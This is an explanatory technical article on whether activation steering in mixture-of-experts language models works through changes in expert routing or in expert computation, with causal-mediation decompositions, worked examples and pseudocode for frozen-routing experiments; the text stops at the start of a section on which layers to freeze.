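# Does activation steering work by changing expert routing or expert computation? Separating the two in mixture-of-experts models

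## Mixture-of-experts layers, activation steering and the question of routing

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A researcher finds a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with some trait, such as a formal tone, and adds that direction to the model's hidden state as it processes text. The technique was first developed on dense models, in which every token (a word or a piece of a word) passes through all the parameters of every layer. Many recent models are instead mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which replace some or all of the feed-forward layers with many smaller networks called experts. A small component called the router selects a few experts to process each token.

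The router selects experts based on the hidden state, which steering changes. A steering vector in an MoE model may therefore alter behaviour by sending tokens to different experts, or by changing the input that the same experts process. Only a few papers, all from 2026, have directly tested which of these happens, and their results partly conflict.

### Inside one mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both take the residual stream as input and add their results back to it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer keeps attention but replaces the feed-forward network with a router and a set of experts.

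Let h be one token's residual stream before it enters the experts. The layer first normalises it, x = Norm(h), to keep its overall size within bounds. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, with normalisation before each attention block and each MoE block.

The router is a matrix R with one row per expert. Multiplying it by the normalised state x gives the router logits z = Rx, which are the experts' raw scores. Top-k selection keeps the k experts with the highest scores, and the layer doesn't run the others for this token. Each selected expert i computes an output Eᵢ(x), and the layer multiplies each output by a gate weight gᵢ and sums the results.

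Models differ in how they compute the gate weights. Many use the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, but they apply it at different points. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) applies it only to the top k logits, so the weights of the selected experts always sum to 1. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do the same, and *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) gives the same rule in a study whose main model is Qwen3-30B-A3B. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to all 64 logits and keeps the eight largest probabilities without rescaling them, so they sum to less than 1.

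Suppose a layer has four experts with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax over all four gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. OLMoE's rule keeps 0.64 and 0.24, while Mixtral's rule rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. If the third logit rises from 0 to 0.9, experts 1 and 2 are still selected, and under Mixtral's rule nothing changes. Under OLMoE's rule their weights fall to 0.57 and 0.21, so the combined output shrinks by about 11 per cent even though each expert's own output is the same. "Routing" therefore has to cover the gate weights as well as the list of selected experts.

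The published equations do not always match the models. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) and *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) each give one general formula, with the softmax over all experts and no rescaling. Both papers test Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, for which the formula is right only up to a factor that varies from token to token. The factor can be large. Marbut and colleagues found that the four selected experts in gpt-oss-20b hold only about 15 per cent of the total probability on average.

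Some models add shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. The rationale in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) is a division of labour, with shared experts serving many kinds of task and the routed ones kept for selective use. Not everyone finds this worthwhile. Muennighoff and colleagues tried a shared expert, saw no benefit and left it out of OLMoE. With Fⱼ for the shared experts, where there are any, the whole layer is:

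h′ = h + Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) + Σ Fⱼ(x), where x = Norm(h)

The first sum runs over the k selected experts and the second over all shared experts. The leading term h is the old state, to which the layer adds its output. Each expert is a small nonlinear network, so shifting its input does not simply shift its output by a fixed amount. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the common form as three matrices with an activation function between them.

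Every MoE layer has its own router, and a token's route is the series of selections over the full depth of the model. How many routes exist depends heavily on the design. At each layer Mixtral has 28 possible pairs of experts, while OLMoE has more than four billion possible sets of eight. Six models recur in the work on steering:

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Total / active parameters (billions) |
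|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 46.7 / 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 20.9 / 3.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5 / 3.3 |
| OLMoE | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 / 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 / 2.4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 32 | 16 | 2 | none | 42.0 / 6.6 |

Active parameters are those used for a single token. The layer and expert counts for Mixtral, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B come from their developers, with those for Qwen3-30B-A3B taken from a table by Qwen. *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) lists the counts for OLMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, and *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) lists them for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite has an ordinary feed-forward network instead of experts. It is also the only one of the six models with shared experts, which makes it harder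 to generalise from it to the others, or from them to it.

### Building and adding a steering vector

Suppose a researcher wants a model to write more formally. She collects two sets of texts that differ as little as possible in anything but formality, for instance the same messages in formal and in casual English. She runs both sets through the model and records the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position. Averaging over each set gives a formal mean μ₊ and a casual mean μ₋, and the steering vector is their difference:

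v = μ₊ − μ₋

Features the two sets share, such as topic and language, largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving a vector v that points from casual towards formal. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at that layer, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes towards casual writing. The researcher uses the same v for every prompt.

Marbut and colleagues trace the additive method to 2023 work by Turner and colleagues, who steered the topic of a model's text. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues extended the method to refusal, where a model declines a request. Refusal has since become the behaviour researchers measure most often in MoE models too.

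The recipe yields a candidate vector for every layer and token position, and the useful strength is not known beforehand. A weak vector has no visible effect, while a strong one can make the text incoherent. Marbut and colleagues compute how far each candidate shifts the model's next-token probabilities, and treat a small shift as a sign that the text will stay coherent. They then add the vector at a single layer. Zhang and colleagues steer at many layers at once, from 16 of the 27 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to 30 of the 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They pick the layers where the two means have the lowest cosine similarity, because the contrasting examples are easiest to tell apart there, and set the strength on held-out examples. Steering studies can therefore differ considerably in the strength of the vector and the number of layers where it is added.

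Marbut and colleagues point out that the residual stream at the end of a layer combines the output of attention, the weighted output of every active expert and everything that earlier layers added. A steering vector computed from the residual stream therefore mixes these contributions. In an MoE model, the formal and casual examples may also have passed through partly different experts. The difference between their means would then partly reflect different routing, even before any steering.

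### One addition, two changes

In a dense model, the added vector changes the input to each feed-forward network and so changes its output. Each layer has only one such network, so steering cannot change which network processes a token.

An MoE layer uses the same normalised state x to compute the router logits and as the input to the experts, so changing x changes both. Adding the vector directly at the router's input, where Zhang and colleagues intervene, shifts the logits by exactly αRv. Adding it to the residual stream before normalisation produces a shift only roughly proportional to αRv, because normalising rescales the sum. In either case, the experts' scores change relative to one another unless the shift is the same for all of them.

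The four experts from before have logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, with k equal to 2 and Mixtral's rule for the gate weights. If the vector, at a strength of 1, lowers the second logit by 0.2 and raises the third by 0.4, the logits become 2, 0.8, 0.4 and −1. Experts 1 and 2 still run, with weights of 0.77 and 0.23. Doubling the strength gives logits of 2, 0.6, 0.8 and −1, so expert 3, which has different parameters, replaces expert 2 and takes over its weight of 0.23. Expert 1 runs throughout, and its output changes gradually as its input moves further with each increase in strength, whereas the set of selected experts changes in jumps.

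Steering also affects the layers after the steered one. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so every later router receives the steering vector along with any changes it caused in the layers between. Attention also carries these changes to later tokens. The first router affected depends on where the vector is added. Marbut and colleagues add theirs at a layer's output, which is mathematically the same as the next layer's input, so it bypasses the nominal layer's router and first reaches the next layer's. Routing drift is an unintended change in router logits or expert selection, at the steered layer or later.

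Once the steered model writes a different word than the unsteered model would, it processes different text from then on, and different text is routed differently. Some of the difference in routing between a steered and an unsteered answer is therefore a result of the changed behaviour rather than its cause.

### Two explanations and what depends on them

A steering vector could make an MoE model more formal in at least two ways. In a routing-mediated effect, the vector works mainly by shifting the hidden state so that the router sends tokens to experts whose outputs favour formal prose. In an expert-computation-mediated effect, the same experts run with similar routing weights but produce more formal output because their input has changed. Both effects can occur in one model at the same time, and part of the vector's influence may reach the output by paths that bypass the routed experts.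 Routing drift may also work against the intended change by sending tokens to experts that handle them badly. Zhang and colleagues hold that it does, while Marbut and colleagues report that ordinary steering works well in MoE models without constraining the routers.

The best way to control a model depends on whether steering works through routing or expert computation. If it works through routing, a steering vector selects experts indirectly, and it may be simpler to set the selection directly. Athmaram and colleagues do this by adding a constant to chosen router logits and leaving the hidden state alone. If steering works through expert computation, changes in routing are a side effect at best, and a sensible method would hold the routing fixed while it shifts the input. The choice of method also affects how predictable steering is, since a small increase in strength can switch a token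 from one expert to another. Jiang and colleagues note that when the experts sit on different processors, the work has to be spread evenly to avoid overloading any one of them. A vector that changed routing on a large scale could upset that balance.

For interpretation, the question is how much we can infer about behaviour from expert selections. These take little space to record, since 64 expert numbers describe a token's whole path through Mixtral. If traits such as formality were encoded in the routing, an auditor could hope to detect them from a log of these selections and identify the experts responsible. If the same experts can produce formal and casual text from slightly different inputs, the log could look almost the same in both cases, and the auditor would need evidence from the hidden states.

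Comparing a steered run with an unsteered one cannot show whether steering works through routing or through expert computation, because steering usually changes both the routing and the experts' inputs. The routing may change without causing any of the new behaviour. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to hold either the routing or the inputs fixed while the other changes.

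## Splitting a steering effect into routing, expert computation and the paths around the experts

Causal mediation analysis is a general statistical theory of experiments that hold one thing fixed while another changes. It measures how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and how much does not. For a steered MoE model, the treatment is the steering vector, the mediator is the routing, and the outcome is the behaviour.

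### Routing as a mediator

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) explains natural direct and indirect effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or alter how well the drug works. The natural direct effect is the effect of giving a patient the drug while holding their aspirin at the amount they would take without it. The natural indirect effect is the effect of withholding the drug but giving the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. According to *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015), Robins and Greenland formalised this split in 1992 as pure direct and indirect effects.

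Pearl also describes a controlled direct effect, which is measured with everyone taking the same prescribed dose of aspirin. In an MoE model, this would mean sending every token to the same preselected experts. Frozen routing gives a natural effect instead, because each token keeps the experts and gate weights it had in the clean run.

Natural effects are hard to measure in patients because nobody can both take a drug and go without it, so medical researchers have to rely on assumptions that remain controversial. Language models avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same text through them under any combination of conditions. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with GPT-2, a family of dense models. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the ratio of the probability of "he" to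 that of "she" from about 0.14 to 13.1. They then ran the model on one sentence while holding chosen neurons at their values from the other, to see how much of the change passed through those neurons. They applied the same method to attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) later introduced path patching, which extends the method from components to the connections between them. The paper uses "freezing" to mean editing some early activations and resetting a later one to the value it has on the same text without the edits. Frozen routing fits that definition because the steering vector is the edit and the routing is what the researcher resets.

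*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the technique to any set of paths. The method copies any quantity that feeds several parts of a network, so that each part can receive a different version. With two copies of an MoE layer's normalised state x, the router can receive the clean version while the experts receive the steered one, which gives the same layer output as freezing the routing. Such runs give a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect, which he obtains by deactivating some causal paths and leaving the others open.

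### Four runs on the same tokens

Let Y(h, r) be the behaviour, expressed as a number, when the hidden states are h and the routing is r. The number could be the probability of a formal word, or the share of questions for which the model prefers the true answer. The subscript 0 marks the clean run and 1 the steered run. Two versions of each quantity give four runs:

| Run | Steering vector | Routing | Behaviour |
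|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | absent | its own | Y(h₀, r₀) |
| Steered | present | its own | Y(h₁, r₁) |
| Frozen routing | present | from the clean run | Y(h₁, r₀) |
| Transplanted routing | absent | from the steered run | Y(h₀, r₁) |

The decomposition consists of a total and three parts that add up to it:

- Total effect: Y(h₁, r₁) − Y(h₀, r₀)
- Effect at frozen routing: Y(h₁, r₀) − Y(h₀, r₀)
- Effect of transplanted routing: Y(h₀, r₁) − Y(h₀, r₀)
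- Interaction: Y(h₁, r₁) − Y(h₁, r₀) − Y(h₀, r₁) + Y(h₀, r₀)

The effect with routing frozen is Pearl's natural direct effect, and the effect of transplanted routing is his natural indirect effect. The interaction measures how much the vector's effect depends on which experts run. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula and calls it mediated interaction.

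In a model with many layers, h₀ and h₁ indicate only whether the researcher adds the steering vector, and the model recomputes everything downstream. In the transplanted run, the first layer with changed routing receives clean inputs, but it uses different experts and so produces a different output. Later layers therefore receive altered inputs even though no steering vector was added. These changes count towards the routing effect because the changed routing caused them.

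### A worked example

Take a single layer with two experts and k equal to 1. The gate weight is 1, so the layer's output is simply that of the selected expert, and a higher output means more of the intended behaviour. The normalised state is x = (1, 0.8, 0). The steering vector is v = (0, 0.4, 0.5), which the researcher adds at the router's input with a strength of 1. The router's rows are R₁ = (1, 0, 0) and R₂ = (0, 1, 0), so the two logits are the first two components of the state. The experts compute:

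E₁(x) = 2x₂ + x₃ and E₂(x) = 0.5x₂ + x₃

In the clean run the logits are 1 and 0.8, so the router picks expert 1, which produces 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. Adding the vector changes the state to (1, 1.2, 0.5) and the logits to 1 and 1.2, so the router switches to expert 2, which produces 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1. With frozen routing, expert 1 processes the steered state and produces 2 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.9. With transplanted routing, expert 2 processes the clean state and produces 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 = 0.4.

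| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.1 − 1.6 | −0.5 |
| Effect at frozen routing | 2.9 − 1.6 | +1.3 |
| Effect of transplanted routing | 0.4 − 1.6 | −1.2 |
| Interaction | 1.1 − 2.9 − 0.4 + 1.6 | −0.6 |

The vector raises the output of expert 1 by 1.3 and that of expert 2 by 0.7, as intended. Steering still fails here because the vector also moves the token to expert 2, whose output is lower for either state. Someone who compared only the clean and steered runs would wrongly conclude that the vector is useless or points the wrong way. The interaction is the difference between the two experts' responses, 0.7 − 1.3, and would be zero if they responded equally. They do respond equally to the third component of v, which adds 0.5 whichever expert runs and does not change the router's logits. Methods that remove the part of a vector that affects the router rely on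 components like this one.

### Dividing the total between routing and computation

The split between routing and computation depends on which change the researcher makes first, although the total is −0.5 either way. Adding the vector first, with the routing frozen, contributes +1.3, and then releasing the routing contributes 1.1 − 2.9 = −1.8. Changing the routing first contributes −1.2, and then adding the vector contributes 1.1 − 0.4 = +0.7.

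Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here means going from the steered routing back to the clean one. In a linear model, the reverse effect is the forward effect with its sign flipped, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. An MoE layer with top-k selection is not linear, so the two effects are not guaranteed to add up to the total.

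Medical statisticians face the same problem. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data*, analysed a trial in which 9,340 patients with diabetes received either the drug liraglutide or a placebo, to find out through which earlier events, such as heart attacks, the drug reduced deaths. In their framework, the effect of switching one step from placebo to drug generally depends on whether the other steps follow the placebo or the drug, and the effects of the separate paths need not add up to the total effect.

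The order also matters when reading results on MoE models. Zhang and colleagues compared steered runs on Mixtral with the routing left free and with it frozen to the clean run's routing. Across four steering methods, the average success rate was 9.5 per cent with free routing and 51.8 per cent with frozen routing. The 42.3-point difference measures the effect of the changed routing when the vector is present, so it includes the interaction. Measuring the effect of the same routing on an unsteered model would require a transplanted run.

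One option is to follow the usual convention in social science, which counts the mediated interaction as part of the indirect effect (*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, 2026). Routing would then receive −1.8 and computation +1.3. Counting the interaction as part of the direct effect is just as consistent, and *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) sets out both ways of dividing a total effect.

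Deng and colleagues avoid the choice by averaging over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, in which each player's share is the average of what the player adds on joining, over all orders in which the players could join. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), it is the only division that satisfies four axioms. In their standard form, these require that:

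- the shares add up to the total;
- interchangeable players receive equal shares;
- a player who never changes the payoff receives nothing;
- shares from separate games add up when the games are combined.

With routing and computation as the two players, averaging splits the interaction in half:

routing share = effect of transplanted routing + ½ × interaction

computation share = effect at frozen routing + ½ × interaction

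In the example, routing receives −1.2 − 0.3 = −1.5 and computation receives 1.3 − 0.3 = +1.0.

The shares are convenient, but they lose information from the four runs, so two models that work in opposite ways can receive identical shares. Consider a behaviour that is either absent (0) or present (1). If either the shifted hidden states or the changed routing is enough to produce it, the effects at frozen and transplanted routing are both 1, the interaction is −1, and each share is ½. If neither change is enough alone but both together are, the two effects are 0, the interaction is +1, and each share is again ½.

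Both cases have parallels in the literature. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug helps the patient even though its natural direct and indirect effects are both zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe the redundant case as a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority is enough to fix the outcome but the other voters aren't necessarily inactive. Similarly, if a behaviour fully survives frozen routing, the routing change was unnecessary, but it might still have produced some of the behaviour on its own.

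The interaction is not necessarily small. Vig and colleagues found that for attention heads in GPT-2, the direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total effect. But for neurons in the small version of GPT-2, the separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, compared with 112.3 when all the neurons changed together. Neither result concerns routing, so measuring the interaction in an MoE model requires all four runs.

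### The strength at which the selection flips

At a lower strength, expert 1 would have kept the token. Let i be a selected expert and j an unselected one with a lower clean logit. At strength α their logits are zᵢ + αRᵢ·v and zⱼ + αRⱼ·v. Setting these equal and solving for α gives the strength at which expert j overtakes expert i:

α* = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)·v)

The numerator is the logit gap in the clean run, and the denominator is the rate at which the vector closes it. If the denominator is zero or negative, expert j never overtakes expert i. In the example the gap is 0.2 and the rate is 0.4, so the selection flips at a strength of 0.5.

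Below that strength the output is 1.6 + 1.3α, and above it 0.4 + 0.7α. As α passes 0.5, the output drops from 2.25 to 0.75. It then rises again, but doesn't return to its clean value of 1.6 until α reaches about 1.7. A researcher who tested strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 would get outputs of 1.86 and 2.12 and conclude that the vector works, while tests at 0.8 and 1 would give 0.96 and 1.1 and lead to the conclusion that it backfires.

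When a layer selects more than one expert, the jump is usually smaller. At the switch, the two experts have equal logits and would receive the same gate weight g, so the layer's output jumps by g times the difference between their outputs. The replaced expert is the lowest-ranked of the k selected, so g can't exceed 1/k. A single flip can therefore matter most in models that select few experts. The limit is 1/2 in Mixtral, where k is 2, and 1/8 in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, where k is 8.

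A researcher can compute these thresholds from the clean run alone only for the first router that the vector reaches. The inputs of later routers depend on α through all the computation in between, including earlier flips. Each token has its own logit gap and therefore its own threshold, so an average over many tokens may change smoothly even though each token's response has jumps.

### Expert selection and gate weights

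The example has no gate-weight effect, because Mixtral's rule always gives a single selected expert a weight of 1. Under OLMoE's rule, the weight is the expert's softmax probability, which steering changes. Expert 1 has a clean probability of 0.55, so the clean output becomes 0.55 × 1.6 = 0.88. The steering vector lowers this probability to 0.45.

Suppose the researcher now freezes only the selection and lets the gate weight follow the steered logits. The output is 0.45 × 2.9 = 1.31, an effect of +0.43. If she also freezes the weight, the output is 0.55 × 2.9 = 1.59, an effect of +0.71. An experimenter might call either run "frozen routing", but only the second holds the whole mediator fixed. In the first, steering still changes the gate weight, so part of the routing effect remains and lowers the measured response from expert 1 by 0.29.

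Athmaram and colleagues found evidence that an expert's selection and its gate weight contribute differently. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they forced the router to select either an expert associated with religion or a random expert, and varied that expert's gate weight. The probability of religious words rose with the weight of the religion expert, but the random expert never raised it above its normal level. At a weight of one eighth, which is an equal share among eight experts, the religion expert had no effect. They conclude that the expert's identity determines the direction of the change and its weight determines the size.

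Their experiment resembles a transplanted run, except that they chose the experts themselves instead of copying them from a steered run. They also argue that each expert receives the same input as before, so any change in the output must come from the choice of experts. But an individual expert's input is unchanged only in the first layer they edited, because the newly selected experts change what later layers receive.

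### Paths around the experts

Frozen routing removes the steering vector's effect on routing and leaves its other effects in place. Some of these come from expert computation, and the rest travel along the bypass paths, which are the residual stream, attention and any shared experts. Steering that still works under frozen routing may therefore depend little or not at all on the routed experts.

A third intervention separates expert computation from the bypass paths. The researcher steers the model as usual but gives the routed experts the inputs they had in the clean run. Subtracting the result from the ordinary steered run gives the contribution of expert computation. If she also freezes the routing, the routed experts reproduce their clean outputs exactly, and any remaining change in behaviour must come through a bypass path.

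The example needs one addition to show this. Suppose the behaviour depends on the expert's output plus the third component of the residual stream, which the vector raises by 0.5. The clean value is still 1.6, but the steered value is now 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, and the total effect is exactly zero. Three further runs show what this zero conceals:

| Routing | Inputs to routed experts | Everything else | Behaviour |
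|---|---|---|---|
| clean | steered | steered | 2.9 + 0.5 = 3.4 |
| clean | clean | steered | 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| steered | clean | steered | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

The effect at frozen routing is 3.4 − 1.6 = 1.8. Of this, the bypass path supplies 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5 and expert computation supplies 3.4 − 2.1 = 1.3. Under the steered routing, expert computation supplies only 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, again because expert 2 responds less to the vector than expert 1 does. The three changes can be combined in eight possible runs and made in six orders. Averaging over the orders gives −1.5 for routing, +1.0 for expert computation and +0.5 for the bypass path.

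In a full model, the boundary between expert computation and bypass depends on how many layers the researcher intervenes on, because a steering vector's effect can pass through attention in one layer and experts in the next. If she restores clean inputs to the experts in only one layer, the effect of experts in all other layers counts as bypass. To isolate the paths that avoid every routed expert, she has to restore clean inputs to the experts in every layer.

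Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that shared experts may serve as a bypass of this kind. When they applied RepE, an existing steering method, without protecting the routing, the rate at which DeepSeek-V2-Lite complied with harmful requests rose by 25 points, compared with 2 to 16.5 points in five models without shared experts. Their results on factual editing support the hypothesis less well, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite gained 23 points while Phi-mini-MoE, which has no shared experts, gained 25. Steering a model while giving only the shared experts inputs from an unsteered run would test the hypothesis more directly than comparing models that differ in many other ways.

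### Experts on inputs the router would not send them

Frozen and transplanted runs can both make an expert process states that the router would have sent to a different expert. In the frozen run of the example, expert 1 processes the state (1, 1.2, 0.5), although the router scores expert 2 higher for it. An expert learns only from tokens that the router sends to it, so training may never have shaped its output on such a state. The value of 2.9 could then be an artefact of the experiment, irrelevant to how steering works when the routing is free.

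Experiments on dense models show that the choice of intervention can change the result of a causal analysis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts ending in a number and a hyphen, which the model continued with another number 88.1 per cent of the time. Adding noise to the input of either of two attention heads reduced this to 82.5 and 83.9 per cent, while substituting a different number left it at 88.0 and 88.3 per cent. They suspect that these heads detect only that the token is a number, which is still true after the substitution but is obscured by noise. They also expect substitution to keep the network's activations closer to normal, but caution that without a known ground truth, nobody can say conclusively which method better reflects the real mechanism.

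How much this matters for frozen routing depends on the purpose of the experiment. If a researcher wants to know whether steering would work better if the original routing were kept, the frozen run is a direct test, because a model can be deployed that way. Pearl makes a similar point about a manufacturer who plans to eliminate a drug's side effect. The manufacturer can learn from the natural direct effect whether the altered drug would still work, even though no patient has yet taken it.

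The objection is stronger when the aim is to explain ordinary steering. Even then, the mismatch in the first affected layer is no larger than αv, the shift that the same vector would impose on a feed-forward network in a dense model. If the selection has only just flipped, the state lies close to the boundary between the two experts, and expert 1 has probably processed many similar states. This reply is much weaker if the forced expert ranks near the bottom of 128 under the steered logits. Researchers can check this by recording the rank of each forced expert and testing whether the mixed runs still produce coherent text.

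An expert given unfamiliar inputs is more likely to degrade the text than to produce the intended behaviour. A frozen run that restores this behaviour, as in the Mixtral comparison by Zhang and colleagues, is therefore hard to dismiss as an artefact. If the behaviour disappears instead, the mismatch between expert and input could be the cause. One control is to repeat the frozen run with a random vector of the same length, which measures how much damage the mismatch does when the vector doesn't encode that behaviour.

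## How to run a frozen-routing experiment

In a frozen-routing experiment, the researcher runs the model several times on the same tokens. She first runs it without the steering vector and records the experts each router selects and their gate weights. She then adds the vector and runs the model again, replacing each router's output with the recorded experts and weights. Her choice of layers, tokens and text determines which effect she measures.

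### The procedure in pseudocode

The function below runs the model once at steering strength alpha. If you pass it a recorded routing, it uses that routing instead of the routers' output.

```
function run(tokens, alpha, recorded = none):
    h = embed(tokens)
    for each layer l:
        h = h + attention(h)
        x = norm(h)
        live[l] = route(R[l] x)        # expert indices and gate weights
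        used[l] = recorded[l] if there is a record, else live[l]
        h = h + weighted sum of E(x) over the experts in used[l]
        if l is the steered layer:
            h = h + alpha * v
    save live
    return score(h), used
```

Four calls give the four scores that the decomposition needs:

```
y_clean,        r0 = run(tokens, 0)
y_steered,      r1 = run(tokens, alpha)
y_frozen,       _  = run(tokens, alpha, recorded = r0)
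y_transplanted, _  = run(tokens, 0,     recorded = r1)
```

The effect at frozen routing is y_frozen − y_clean. Shared experts, if the model has any, run as usual on the steered state.

The function computes the live routing even when it doesn't use it. The live routing shows how the router would have ranked each forced expert, and so how unfamiliar that expert's input is likely to be. It also helps catch bugs. The vector is added to the output of the steered layer, so the clean and steered runs should route tokens identically up to and including that layer. Any difference there comes from a programming error or numerical noise.

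Overwriting the router's output is safer than overwriting its logits, because raising a logit far enough to force a selection also increases that expert's gate weight. *T1* (2026), which describes a system for training models to work in a computer terminal, forces recorded selections by wrapping the router instead of rewriting it.

RARE, a steering method by Zhang and colleagues, holds the routing fixed in another way. At chosen layers, it compares the steered state with one stored from a clean run and removes every difference that would change the router logits. The experts receive the same corrected state, so that part of the steering vector doesn't reach them either. Overwriting the router's output leaves the experts' steered inputs intact, so it is better for separating routing from expert computation.

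### Routing replay in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train MoE models with reinforcement learning already make the models reuse recorded routing on a large scale. In this training, the model writes answers, a scoring program rewards the good ones, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. For each token, the trainer computes the ratio of its probability under the current parameters to its probability under the parameters that produced the answer. In an MoE model, this ratio can jump because the router has switched experts. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reported that about 10 per cent of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base activated for the same text changed after each update. Zheng, Liu and colleagues stabilised training by storing the old selections and reusing them under the new parameters, which they called Routing Replay.

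*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced a second mismatch to software. Many training systems use one program to write answers and another to update the model, and the two can select different experts even with the same parameters and tokens. The paper's version of replay, Rollout Routing Replay, records the selections while the model writes and forces them during training. One training run on Qwen3-30B-A3B collapsed after 60 steps without replay but completed all 180 with it. In a separate speed test on about 203 million tokens, replay added roughly 3.5 per cent to the running time.

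Recorded routing also takes up little storage. Ma and colleagues calculate that the expert indices for one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B take up 768 bytes, or two bytes for each of eight experts in 48 layers. Storing the gate weights at the same precision doubles this. For a steering experiment with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, the indices and weights together would take up less than a gigabyte.

One of their measurements is structured like a frozen-routing experiment, but it changes the software instead of adding a steering vector. They compared the token probabilities from the two programs using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It was 0.0015 with free routing and 0.00075 with replay, compared with 0.00064 for a dense model from the same family. Making both programs use the same experts therefore removed about half of the discrepancy.

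Replay is still used to stabilise training, though its developers disagree about whether it is needed. Zheng and colleagues replaced it with a training objective based on the probability of whole answers, because replay adds memory and communication overhead and may limit the model's capacity. Other groups have extended replay to entire multi-turn conversations (*Miles v0.1*, 2026) and to predicted rather than recorded expert selections (*PR2*, 2026). *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the common aim as optimising an MoE model like a dense one.

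These systems show that forced routing is practical under mild conditions. Ma and colleagues attribute the mismatches to nearly tied experts, where a tiny numerical difference decides which is chosen. But a strong steering vector can create much larger gaps between the experts' router scores, and frozen routing may then force an expert that the live router ranks low.

Freezing the routing is also different from freezing the router's parameters. When Ma and colleagues froze only the parameters during training, the model still collapsed around step 120. Steering never changes these parameters, so freezing them would have no effect in a steering experiment.

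### Expert indices, gate weights or both

Replay usually freezes only the expert indices. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives the rule for the gate weights, in which S is the recorded set of experts and z are the live router logits:

gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), where i is in S and the sum runs over all j in S

Ma and colleagues recompute the weights because training signals must reach the router through them. A steering experiment involves no training, so this reason doesn't apply. A researcher who reuses replay code unchanged will freeze the expert selection but not the weights.

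The four experts from the first section show the difference. Their clean logits were 2, 1, 0 and −1, and steering at double strength changed them to 2, 0.6, 0.8 and −1. With k equal to 2 and Mixtral's rule, the gate weights are:

| What the run freezes | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.77 | not selected | 0.23 |
| Indices | 0.80 | 0.20 | not selected |
| Indices and gate weights | 0.73 | 0.27 | not selected |
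| Gate weights, matched by rank | 0.73 | not selected | 0.27 |

The whole mediator stays fixed only if you freeze both the expert indices and their weights. If you freeze only the indices, the vector still shifts weight from expert 2 to expert 1. The difference in behaviour between this run and the one with both frozen measures how much that shift matters.

Freezing only the weights is ambiguous because expert 3 was not selected in the clean run and has no recorded weight. In the table, it is given the weight of the clean-run expert at the same rank. Applying the softmax to the clean logits of experts 1 and 3 would instead give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. This requires recording all the router logits, which in Qwen3-30B-A3B take 16 times as much space as the indices. Both versions estimate the effect of exchanging experts while the weights stay fixed, but their estimates can differ.

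Published descriptions do not always specify whether freezing the routing included the gate weights. Zhang and colleagues, for example, write only that they preserved Mixtral's clean routing decisions. If they did not also preserve the gate weights, their frozen runs still contain part of the routing effect.

### Which layers to freeze

The next choice is how many routers to hold at their clean output. The options measure different things:

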